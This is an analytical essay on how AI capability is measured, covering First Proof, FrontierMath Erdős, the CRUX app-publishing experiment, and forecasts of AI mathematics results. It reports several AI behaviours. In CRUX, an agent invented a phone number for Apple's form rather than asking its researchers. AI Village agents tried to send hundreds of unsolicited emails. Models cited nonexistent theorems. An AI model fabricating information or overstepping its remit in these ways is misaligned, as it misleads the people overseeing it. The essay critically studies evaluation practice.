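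Even with a perfect answer key, Tier 4 problems would differ from research, because somebody had already chosen each question and knew it had an answer that could be written as a number or formula. A mathematician often doesn't know whether a conjecture is true, or whether it is worth a month's work. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Astra scored only 3% in a test on 68 open Erdős problems.

Astra's near-perfect score and its 3% are compatible because a percentage depends on how hard the questions are. A 5% success rate means odds of 1 to 19, while 40 out of 41 means odds of 40 to 1, which is 760 times higher. Suppose, as a simplification, that better models multiplied the odds by 760 on every kind of mathematics problem. Where the old odds were 1 to 20,000, the new success rate would still be only about 4%. The same improvement could bring scores close to the maximum on one benchmark and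 barely raise them on another.

Other abilities did not improve at the same pace. Astra scored far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Tier 4, but Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave both models 61 on its broad Intelligence Index, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Lee found a similar pattern in Epoch's indices in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. For anyone choosing a model for programming, the software score was more informative than the month's most famous mathematics result.

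## Controlled tests on a few hard tasks

A large benchmark needs tasks that a program can score cheaply, which rules out most research and long projects. Some groups instead test AI systems on a few hard tasks under controlled conditions. First Proof gives them ten research problems whose solutions are not yet published, and FrontierMath Erdős gives them 68 open conjectures. The CRUX experiment required a single agent to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store.

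### First Proof's informal start

Mathematicians often prove small results months before they publish them. Such a result comes from real research and has a known answer, but no model should have had access to the proof. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) gathered ten such results in *First Proof*, mostly lemmas from larger works, with proofs of about five pages or less. They posted the questions with encrypted answers in February 2026 and invited anyone to try them before the answers came out on the 13th.

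They warned that the questions were not a benchmark, because ten were too few and there was no grading scheme. In their own trials, they gave each system one attempt per question and did not follow up. The best public systems struggled with many of the questions.

The mathematician Daniel Litt estimated in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that "combined, the models solved maybe eight of the problems." The models also produced thousands of pages of garbage. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that companies' internal systems did far better than their public ones.

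Those eight problems are not any one system's score. Anyone could enter, with any amount of help, and nobody verified how much of the work the AI had done alone. The first batch had a fixed list of problems, so readers knew how many problems the eight came from. But as with anecdotes, they did not know how many attempts each solution took.

### The second batch

For the second batch, which ran from March to June 2026, the organisers tested the systems themselves and paid experts to grade the answers. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Contributors submitted problems with proofs of at most eight pages and promised not to work for AI companies until the end of September. Before the test, each also wrote down what was new in the proof and how hard it had been to find.

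The organisers wanted problems that needed an unusual idea, and they dropped two whose answers followed quickly from existing papers. In trials lasting up to 30 minutes per problem, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 solved none of the ten that remained. These ten are therefore probably harder for a model than typical research lemmas, so a score of 50% doesn't mean a model can prove half of the lemmas a mathematician needs. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on conjectures sampled at random, which is a better way to estimate typical performance.

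The four systems each received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer, with one attempt and no human contact. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt per problem, and the other three were academic harnesses. ProofCouncil came from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, with help from Liam Price, the amateur who had found proofs of Erdős problems with GPT-5.2 Pro. It relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, as did the harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

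Thirty mathematicians refereed the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written them. At least two read each one, and the editors then rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as a pass. To separate minor from major errors, the organisers asked the referees whether they would trust a specialist to fix the problem without checking the correction. Counting the editors' decisions gives these results:

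| System | Passed | Submitted | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | 9 | $3,186 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 10 | $117 |
| UCLA harness | 5 | 10 | $4,799 |
| Princeton Momus | 1 | 10 | $1,014 |

For seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems passed. People tend to quote this combined figure, which describes the result for someone who runs all four systems and can pick out the correct answers. Adding a fifth system could raise it but not lower it. The best single system passed on six problems, and 17 of the 39 submissions (44%) passed.

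The individual scores are inexact. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors. Abouzaid and colleagues think ProofCouncil could well have passed, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did. Timeouts also corrupted parts of Momus's run. Some answers were close to the pass mark, so Howlett gives ProofCouncil "six or seven" and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro "four to five".

Problem 3 shows how much the grading depended on judgement. The task was to find the values of a probability p for which a certain inequality holds. ProofCouncil settled the question for only some values. The contributors had no complete answer either, since their proof covered only values below 10⁻⁴⁶. The referees found ProofCouncil's mathematics correct and new, and passed it.

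Ten problems are also too few to rank systems that are close in ability. On the nine problems ProofCouncil answered, it passed two that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed and failed none that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed. If two equally good systems differed on two problems, the same system would pass both half the time. The harness may well have helped, but it cost 27 times as much, and the scores alone can't show that the money was well spent.

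### What the contributors wrote beforehand

The contributors' statements make some of the results much easier to interpret. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had spent about four years, off and on, proving a conjecture about paper Möbius bands, and submitted a variant of it as Problem 2. Schwartz predicted that a good graduate student who knew the published proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. Schwartz would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike the published one.

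Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting Schwartz's published proof. ProofCouncil followed parts of it line by line, down to the labels on the diagram, without citing it. The result is good evidence that these systems can find a relevant proof and adapt it to a new setting, but not that they could have invented it. Schwartz had described both outcomes in advance, so nobody could later present the easier one as the harder one.

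The statements also show that the time people needed is a poor guide to how hard a problem is for a model. Problem 6 came out of four or five months of serious effort by two mathematicians, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11. Problem 4 had taken Larry Guth of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about two weeks at a third of normal working time, and every system failed it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro based its proof on an equivalent theorem that it attributed to one of Guth's own papers, but the paper contains no such theorem. An anecdote about how many months an expert needed is therefore weaker evidence of a model's ability than it seems.

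ProofCouncil's best result was on Problem 5, which had taken its contributors four to five weeks. For $313, the harness found a different proof that established a somewhat stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

The failures often looked convincing. According to the referees, the systems tended to write out routine steps in great detail and then pass quickly over the hardest one, calling it "standard" or citing a paper that didn't contain the result. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 5 failed because it quoted a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere. A referee thought a non-expert would have trouble finding the error. Errors like this are the main reason the grading was expensive.

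### The third batch

The third batch, in October 2026, allowed proofs of up to 12 pages. Referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. They gave negative marks for wrong answers, so a system scored higher by leaving a problem blank than by answering it wrongly. First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra seven. Every problem was solved by at least one system.

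First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists three other entrants: MerLean, an academic harness based on OpenAI models; Siege, Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5; and Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that MerLean's solutions passed for four problems, Siege's for three and Humanize's for none. Siege left five problems blank, so it was right on three of the five it answered. Someone who can't check proofs may be better off with such a system than with one that answers all ten and gets four right.

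Part of the progress is lower cost. GPT-6 Astra's run cost $36, compared with $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June, and the cost of ProofCouncil's run fell from about $3,200 to $1,888. Citations improved too, but referees still found them adequate in only four of Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's.

The rise in scores is weaker evidence. First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second batch. That implies ProofCouncil had scored seven, although the editors had passed only six of its answers. The organisers may have given it credit for the problem it lost to server errors. OpenAI's score rose from five to seven, but the two batches contained different problems. Even if both OpenAI models had a 60% chance of solving each problem, their scores would differ by two or more about half the time. Other evidence leaves little doubt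 that Astra is the better of the two at mathematics, but these 20 problems could not establish that.

Humanize's score of zero is a clearer result. Every answer it submitted contained major errors, and reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from December 2025. First Proof concluded that open-weight models lag much further behind in research mathematics than the roughly four months Epoch AI had measured on general benchmarks. But the test included only one open-weight model, in one harness, and a fault in the harness could have caused some of the failures. The organisers plan to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

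### Why the batches don't add up

The three batches had eight, seven and ten problems that somebody solved, or 25 out of 30 in total. This total doesn't measure the performance of any one system or the results from any one period. Anybody using any model could contribute to the first count, while the second covers four systems and the third covers five. The maximum length of a proof rose from about five pages to eight and then 12. The scoring also changed. In February, people on a message board decided which solutions were right. In June, an answer with a small, easily corrected error could pass, and by October the scoring had changed again.

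Comparing one system's scores across batches is more sensible, but the problems and the grading still differ. ProofCouncil also changed its underlying models between June and October, so its rise from six to nine combines the effects of better models, a revised harness and new problems.

No one can repeat a batch later under the original conditions, either. Jiang and colleagues report that Ansatz, a newer harness from UCLA, passed on all ten problems of the second batch, including Guth's. But a model, not referees, judged those answers, and some of the runs continued earlier searches. First Proof had also published the human solutions on 10 June, so a later run can't exclude contamination as firmly as the original test did. Jiang and colleagues warn that their figures differ from expert validation, and the ten passes are not comparable with the five that UCLA's earlier harness earned from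 referees.

OpenAI and Anthropic have given unrestricted donations to First Proof. The foundation says it spends them only on scientific work and outreach. Anonymous grading and published referee reports make favouritism less of a worry than in a test that a company runs itself.

### FrontierMath Erdős

First Proof's problems all have short proofs that somebody has already found. Adamczewski and Bloom wanted to test models on unsolved problems. Bloom picked 65 from 652 open problems on the Erdős website for their interest and difficulty, requiring that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Some problems have several parts, so there are 68 conjectures in total.

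The benchmark accepts only formal proofs because there are no known answers to compare against. Each conjecture is a statement in Lean, and the model has to prove it or its negation. A program then checks that the proof is valid, uses only the permitted axioms and proves exactly the original statement. Every model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it does have an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

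In the results published in September 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) resolved none.

A pricing mistake complicates Astra's score. OpenAI had not yet announced Astra's prices, so the harness used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to more than $540. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and excluded a third solution, which had cost $405. They could not correct for the budget shown to Astra while it worked, which was larger than what it really had left and might have changed how it paced itself.

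### The extra attempts

Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra further attempts at most of the conjectures, with larger budgets and varying settings. These don't count towards the benchmark score. Including the benchmark run, Astra resolved five conjectures at least once:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
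| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. Continuing to double gives a set of n numbers whose largest member is 2ⁿ⁻¹. In 1931, Erdős conjectured that the largest member of any such set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by proving that the largest member can be smaller than any given fraction of 2ⁿ if n is large enough.

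The repeats show how consistently Astra solved each problem, which its score of two does not. Its two official successes came on the conjectures it solved every time, so luck had little to do with them. It solved Problems 548 and 571 only some of the time. A single report that Astra had proved either one would have been true, but a second user with the same model might well have got no proof.

The repeats also help compare the models. On the benchmark alone, a score of 0 out of 68 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 4%, which is higher than Astra's 3%. But Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, each time for less than $300, while the other four models failed both. If those models had even a 50% chance on each problem, all eight attempts would fail only 0.4% of the time.

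Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that the six disproofs of problem 74 use three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also use three. This is some evidence that Astra was not reciting a solution it had seen, because recitation would tend to produce the same argument each time.

Astra failed all 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other conjectures. Together, these failures put its average chance of success per attempt below about 2%. The limit for any single conjecture is much looser, since three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%.

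All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each of the five conjectures. The 14 successful attempts account for less than $4,600 of the total. A company that published only those 14 could truthfully have reported an average of about $330 per proof.

### Five complaints about announced successes

Adamczewski and Bloom designed the benchmark in response to five complaints about how people announce AI's mathematical results. They took four from Tao, including the reporting bias discussed earlier, and added a fifth, the lack of comparisons between models.

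| Complaint | What the benchmark does about it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Failures go unreported | Fixes the conjectures in advance and reports every result | One mathematician's taste decided the list |
| Costs are unknown | Sets and publishes a budget | The meter was wrong for Astra |
| People may have guided the model | Runs every model alone in a published harness | People still choose the formal statements |
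| The answer may already be in print | Uses only open problems | A solution may still be a small variation on known methods |
| Nobody compares models on the same problems | Gives every model the same 68 | Four scores of 0% can't be ranked |

The first three problems are nearly solved. Contamination is harder, partly because a conjecture guards against it only until someone resolves it. Later models may then train on the proof, and the benchmark's users will have to drop that conjecture from comparisons. The set could shrink quickly. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. The release included the total number of problems tried, but the prompts for only ten of the results.

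Because the benchmark requires formal proofs, its score measures skill at formalisation as well as mathematics, and could be much too low as a measure of mathematics alone. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean, especially if the argument depends on standard theorems that Lean's library lacks. The benchmark also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply some famous unsolved problem, though mathematicians would often consider that a major result.

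The 68 conjectures are not fully independent either. Seven concern Sidon sets, in which all sums of two members are different, and a single new idea might conceivably settle all seven and raise a score by ten percentage points.

### One agent and one iPhone app

In May 2026, Kapoor and colleagues described a test with only one task. Their project CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) runs what they call open-world evaluations, which are long, messy tasks in real settings. People may help with incidental obstacles, and researchers study the logs closely instead of calculating a score.

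In the first experiment, the agent had to create and publish a simple iPhone app. Many benchmarks already test programming, so the researchers were more interested in the bureaucracy: certificates, a privacy policy, Apple's forms and the review. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in a harness called OpenClaw. It had a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail, and it knew this was an evaluation.

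The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to intervene five times. According to the researchers, four interventions were unavoidable because Apple's rules required a person or the harness had crashed. The fifth happened because the agent forgot where to find login details it already had. After asking for help, it found a stored key and continued.

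The run cost about $1,000. The agent spent only $25 of that building and submitting the app, and the rest checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through the wait, without being told to, it handed the checks to subagents and kept shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent invented one from a range reserved for fiction instead of asking the researchers, who noticed only when they reviewed the logs. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been trying to avoid asking for help, because they had told it that they would count avoidable requests. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing and its App Store picture has formatting errors, so approval was a weak check of quality.

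### The case for a single run

Kapoor and colleagues expect people to dismiss such tests as unscientific, and admit that the tests have real limitations. Nobody can reproduce a run exactly, and variation between runs can be larger than the difference between two agents. But they argue that a single run can show what agents can do at their best, while a benchmark estimates average performance. A regulator or an app store may need to know what agents can do at their best because an ability that now requires favourable conditions may soon be common. The researchers told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it, because agents might soon submit apps in large numbers.

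That argument holds for capability. One published app refutes the claim that agents can't get through Apple's process, and that may be enough for a warning to Apple. Like any single success, it is very weak evidence of reliability. The run also didn't test how the agent would respond to a rejection, a hard part of the process, because Apple raised no substantive objections.

Studying a run closely can reveal behaviour that a larger number of automatically scored runs would miss. Scoring a hundred runs only by whether Apple approved the app would have counted the invented phone number as a success every time. But one run can't show whether the agent usually invents missing details or did so only once. The log is good evidence that the behaviour occurs and a reason to look for it elsewhere.

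CRUX differs from an anecdote mainly because the researchers chose the task and defined success before the run. They also did two rehearsals, stopping before submission, and fixed several faults in the setup. Rehearsing was sensible, but it means the published run was not the agent's first attempt at the task. Future experiments will be most informative if the group also publishes the failures. Otherwise, a series of single runs will have the same reporting bias as social media posts.

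### Rules for reporting a single run

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed similar experiments and conclude that almost every published one omits something important, such as public logs or a record of human help. They recommend six practices.

Researchers should say what ability a run is meant to test and what they would conclude if it succeeded. When Anthropic's agents wrote a compiler, enthusiasts said the agents had done months of expert work in days, and critics said the program was well below professional standards. Both were right, and a clear statement of purpose would have prevented much of the argument.

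Researchers should also record when, why and how people intervened. Even a careful record leaves room for judgement. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this about the harness crash, which they blamed on the infrastructure rather than the agent. Publishing the logs lets others challenge such judgements. Outsiders may also find behaviour that the original team missed, because the logs of a long run can reach hundreds of millions of tokens.

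Another recommendation is to have a second agent watch the run as it happens. In AI Village, a project in which agents pursue open-ended goals, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails, which a review afterwards would be too late to stop. The other two recommendations are to rehearse the setup and to report the cost.

These rules would have settled most of the questions about Kabasares's ten months of code, because readers could have seen the six prompts and what o1 received. But none of the six rules explicitly requires researchers to report how many earlier runs they abandoned. This omission is more serious when rehearsals are allowed, because a team could call a failed attempt a rehearsal. Kapoor and colleagues disclosed both of their rehearsals, and a rule should require everyone to do so.

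Mathematical results need further disclosures. The checklist in *From Solvers to Research* also covers whether a formal statement matches the intended problem and whether the result is original.

### Comparing the designs

| | First Proof, third batch | FrontierMath Erdős | CRUX app experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 solved but unpublished problems | 68 open conjectures | 1 app |
| Human help during the run | none | none | 5 interventions |
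| Checking | about 30 expert referees | Lean, automatically | Apple's review and a study of the logs |
| Repeatability | needs new problems each time | good until somebody solves the conjectures | poor |
| Cost of running the AI | $36 for Astra, $1,888 for ProofCouncil | about $20,000 for a full run at the $300 limit | about $1,000 |

The costs in the table leave out people's time, and counting it reverses the order of the two mathematics tests. First Proof is cheap to run, far cheaper than FrontierMath Erdős, but every new system needs expert referees, and every new batch needs mathematicians willing to hold back their results. Once the statements for FrontierMath Erdős exist, checking another model's proofs takes almost no human work.

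A failure also means something different in each test. Each First Proof problem has a short proof, so a system that fails has missed something a person found. A failure on FrontierMath Erdős may show only that the conjecture is extremely hard, or impossible to settle from Lean's axioms. First Proof is therefore the better test for systems that can do some research mathematics but not all of it, at least until they routinely solve all ten problems. FrontierMath Erdős leaves more room to measure stronger systems, but it can't yet distinguish between most models at the low end of its scale.

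CRUX can't rank models, but it is the only one of these tests in which the agent had to deal with outside institutions. A few repeats would make it much more informative. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, so ten more runs that stopped just before submission would have cost about $250. They would have given a first estimate of how often the agent makes something up when it lacks information that a form requires.

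## How well earlier demonstrations and scores predicted later results

A demonstration or a score describes one model, but people also use it to guess what later models will do. Mathematics in 2026 is a good test of such guesses. In six months, AI went from its first solution of a famous open problem to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### The unit distance counterexample

Suppose you place n points on a plane and count the pairs exactly 1 unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946, Paul Erdős showed that a rescaled grid does slightly better, with about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

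On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, its proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a positive number that stays the same as n grows. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

OpenAI disclosed more than companies usually do. It described the model as general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics and no software for searching through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians had checked the proof. The company also published a chart of how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computation, which is evidence of reliability on that problem. But it said only that the model had been working through "a collection of Erdős problems", without saying how many problems the collection contained or how many times the model had failed.

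Nine mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that a human paper with this result would have deserved acceptance by the *Annals of Mathematics*, and that no earlier AI proof had come close, Quanta Magazine reported. Jacob Tsimerman called the construction "intimidating". Many of the Erdős problems solved that winter had stayed open through neglect, but Noga Alon of Princeton believed that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about this one. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), Daniel Litt calls the proof the first autonomous AI result that was exciting in itself.

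Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, was more measured. When asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians something new about the problem, Bloom answered "a moderated yes". Bloom also predicted that the coming months and years would bring similar successes in many other areas of mathematics.

A careful reader in May could have concluded that AI was able to solve at least one important problem. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* uses the term "existence proof" for such results. The result supported Bloom's forecast more strongly if OpenAI had tried fewer problems. Suppose the model could solve either 5% of comparably hard problems or only 0.1%. If OpenAI had tried 50, the chance of at least one success was 92% in the first case and 5% in the second, a likelihood ratio of about 19. If it had tried 600, roughly the number still open on Bloom's site, the ratio was only 2.2. Either way,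 the reader should have expected more successes than they did before the result.

Days later, according to Liu, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. A second success by another company's model made it less likely that the first was a fluke. It would be weaker evidence if Anthropic started after OpenAI's announcement, because people would already have known that the conjecture was false and that they should look for a counterexample.

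### From one result to 372

Bloom's forecast came true within eleven weeks. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August, covers problems in eight areas, from sphere packing to lattice cryptography. One result is that some groups are non-sofic, meaning that finite permutations cannot approximate them. An internal version of Astra found the arguments, and all ten results have proofs in Lean.

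According to OpenAI's post, the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total, or about $200 per problem. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took the figure to be less than $2,000 per problem. If $2,000 is the total, cost estimates based on Willison's figure are about ten times too high.

OpenAI started training another internal model on 28 August. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, it had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. On 6 October the company released 722 papers on 372 problems, and this time it said how many it had tried:

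| OpenAI's announcement | Problems with results | Problems tried | Checking at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 1 | not disclosed | outside mathematicians |
| August | 10 | not disclosed | Lean proofs for all ten |
| October | 372 | about 4,000 | about half unverified |

The 372 results amount to 9.3% of the problems tried. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI described 63% of the results as full solutions. Counting only those, the rate is about 5.9%. By 10 October, 42% of the results, or about 3.9% of the problems tried, had a complete Lean certificate. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by then and repaired 14. These corrections barely change the overall rate, but reviewers had only had a few days to find mistakes.

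OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If a failed attempt used about as much computation as a successful one, the full cost was nearer $1,100 to $11,000 per result.

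The unit distance result was a good sign of what was coming, even though OpenAI had selected it. But readers could not have told from the May announcement whether to expect ten more results by October or several hundred.

### Whether low scores misled

In September, weeks before the release, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, or 3%, and four other models resolved none. In June, the best system in First Proof's second batch had passed on six of ten problems. These scores were far too low to be treated as limits on what AI could do that autumn.

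The FrontierMath Erdős scores were sound, but they measured Astra, while the October results came from the newer model. A chart that OpenAI published on 8 September compares the two models on a selected set of open problems. 第一财经's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), a report from a Chinese business outlet, puts the newer model's best pass rate at nearly 48%, almost three times Astra's best. Astra must have reached about 16% on that set, compared with 3% on FrontierMath Erdős.

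The 3% and 16% results both came from versions of Astra, so the gap between them reflects the choice of problems and the test conditions. FrontierMath Erdős also required the model to write its proof in Lean within the budget. The 16% and 48% results came from the same set of problems, so the gap between them mostly reflects the newer model, though the amount of computation may also have differed. The newer model got results on only 9.3% of the 4,000 problems in the October release, so 48%, like 3%, was not a general success rate.

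A larger budget probably explains less. Leech and colleagues estimate that three hours of ChatGPT Pro costs about as much as the $300 that FrontierMath Erdős allowed for each attempt. But some of the most famous results required far larger budgets. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents needed about 88 hours for their proof about fluid flow, plus 17 hours for the Lean version. OpenAI also did not use its standard procedure for its result on the Riemann zeta function.

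Readers could have combined the two September figures to make a rough forecast. On OpenAI's selected problems, the new model had about 4.7 times Astra's odds of success. Multiplying Astra's odds on FrontierMath Erdős by the same factor gives a success rate of about 12%. This forecast assumes the improvement carries over to the second set of problems, which nobody had shown. It would still have been a better guide to the new model than Astra's 3%.

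Private failures also go out of date. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes an account by the mathematician Xiaolei Wu, who had tried many times to get ChatGPT to settle whether Thompson's group F, a famous mathematical object, is "amenable". The question was on OpenAI's list of solved problems. Wu supposed that the earlier attempts had failed because they lacked the newest model or enough tokens. If so, they showed the limits of the version of ChatGPT available to Wu and were poor evidence of how hard the problem was for AI.

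### From part of the Riemann hypothesis to all of it

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The zeta function takes complex numbers as inputs, and all its "nontrivial" zeros have a real part between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that this real part is always 1/2. If it is true, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by at most about √x, ignoring slowly growing factors.

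Before October, nobody had ruled out zeros in any band of fixed width inside the strip. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof eliminated a quarter of the strip. It also limited the error in the prime count to about x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶, that limit is about 10¹⁴, compared with about 10⁸ under the full hypothesis.

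Leech and colleagues cite the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote that no one had imagined proving such a strong partial result without also proving the full hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's models, produced the full proof 45 days later, on 20 November. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked at a dinner the night before the full proof came whether an AI proof was still several years away. He answered that one shouldn't be sure of such things any more, partly because of the October result.

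The October result was therefore useful evidence about the November one, even though it came from a competitor's model. Decades of failed human attempts had given little reason to expect that current AI could make progress on the problem, and the October result showed that it could. But a partial success does not guarantee a full one soon afterwards. The July counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture covered three dimensions and above, and in November Liu still described the two-dimensional case as wide open.

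Computer-checked results have also held up better than others. On the day of the Riemann proof, Aaronson noted that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed a retraction, while several uncertified results had. Readers could have used the certificates to help decide which of the October results to rely on.

### Counting on a fixed list

By December, there were too many announcements for anyone to judge the pace of progress by following the news. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) instead took the 100 open problems in mathematics that papers mention most often and found that 32 had been solved in the previous six months.

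A fixed list of problems lets readers calculate the share solved from scattered reports, because the total is known. Any problem without a reported solution counts as unsolved, whether a hundred teams failed at it in private or nobody tried, so the count doesn't depend on companies reporting their failures. Ten articles about one proof still add only one solution, so publicity doesn't inflate the count.

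Thirty-two of the well-known problems on the same list were solved in the latest six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. The recent rate of 64 a year is 16 times that record and at least 70 times the earlier average.

Whoever compiles the list has to choose problems without regard to whether they have been solved. Removing each problem once it is solved will make it seem that none ever are, and adding problems because AI has just solved them will make the solution rate too high. Ranking problems by how often papers mention them depends less on the compiler's taste, but the papers have to predate the solutions, because a sensational proof produces many new mentions.

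ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) is another list, ranked by language models that compared problems in pairs. It keeps resolved problems from earlier editions at their original ranks. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release claimed proofs for 90 of the top 500, or 18%. That is lower than djbinder's 32%, but it covers only one release from one company, and the list is longer.

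The 32% combines the work of several companies, many models, unknown numbers of attempts and varying amounts of human help, so it is not the chance that an attempt succeeds. The number of First Proof problems that at least one system solved is similar in this respect. The 32% is a good starting point for estimating whether a famous problem will still be open next year, but not for a mathematician deciding whether to spend an evening on one with ChatGPT.

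djbinder's count also corrects an impression that the best-known demonstrations had created. The unit distance and Jacobian results were both counterexamples, so it was natural to suspect that AI was mainly good at finding those. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, however, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release, the share was 21%. Two memorable cases were too few to reveal what kind of mathematics AI was best at.

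### Marcus's two objections

In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) argued on 7 October that the release revealed almost nothing about the system behind it. Outsiders did not know how often the system failed or how far its abilities extended beyond mathematics. Marcus wrote that it might be a step towards general intelligence or "just a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data".

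The complaint about the failure rate was fair for the August results but mostly out of date for October. OpenAI said its repository included figures on the number of problems attempted, and the total of about 4,000 implies that roughly 91% produced no result in the release. But Henry Wilton objected, in reactions collected by Proofs and Prompts, that OpenAI had not explained how it selected the problems. Choosing problems for their suitability would give a higher success rate than choosing them at random.

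Marcus's question about abilities outside mathematics is harder to answer, because almost all the famous demonstrations were proofs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is a useful test because it gave AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. Human judges decided whether each result was at least as good as the professional's. No program like Lean can check an architectural drawing for a client, so success requires much more than skill with formal proofs.

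In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. AI therefore made broad progress outside mathematics too. But these scores don't settle Marcus's question about the model behind the October release, because that model was neither Fable 5.2 nor the Astra that Anthropic listed. The models may also have improved at freelance work through separate training, rather than through whatever made them better at proofs.

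Progress was also much slower outside mathematics. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the best models' odds of success rose about 760-fold in the 14 months to September 2026. On the Remote Labor Index, the increase from 2.5% to Astra's 21% multiplied the odds by about ten, and even Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional on most projects. The comparison is rough because part of the rise on Tier 4 came from corrections to the benchmark, and the two tests started from different models. The difference is still so large that a mathematical breakthrough is a poor basis for predicting equal progress in, say, video editing.

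### Developers who felt faster

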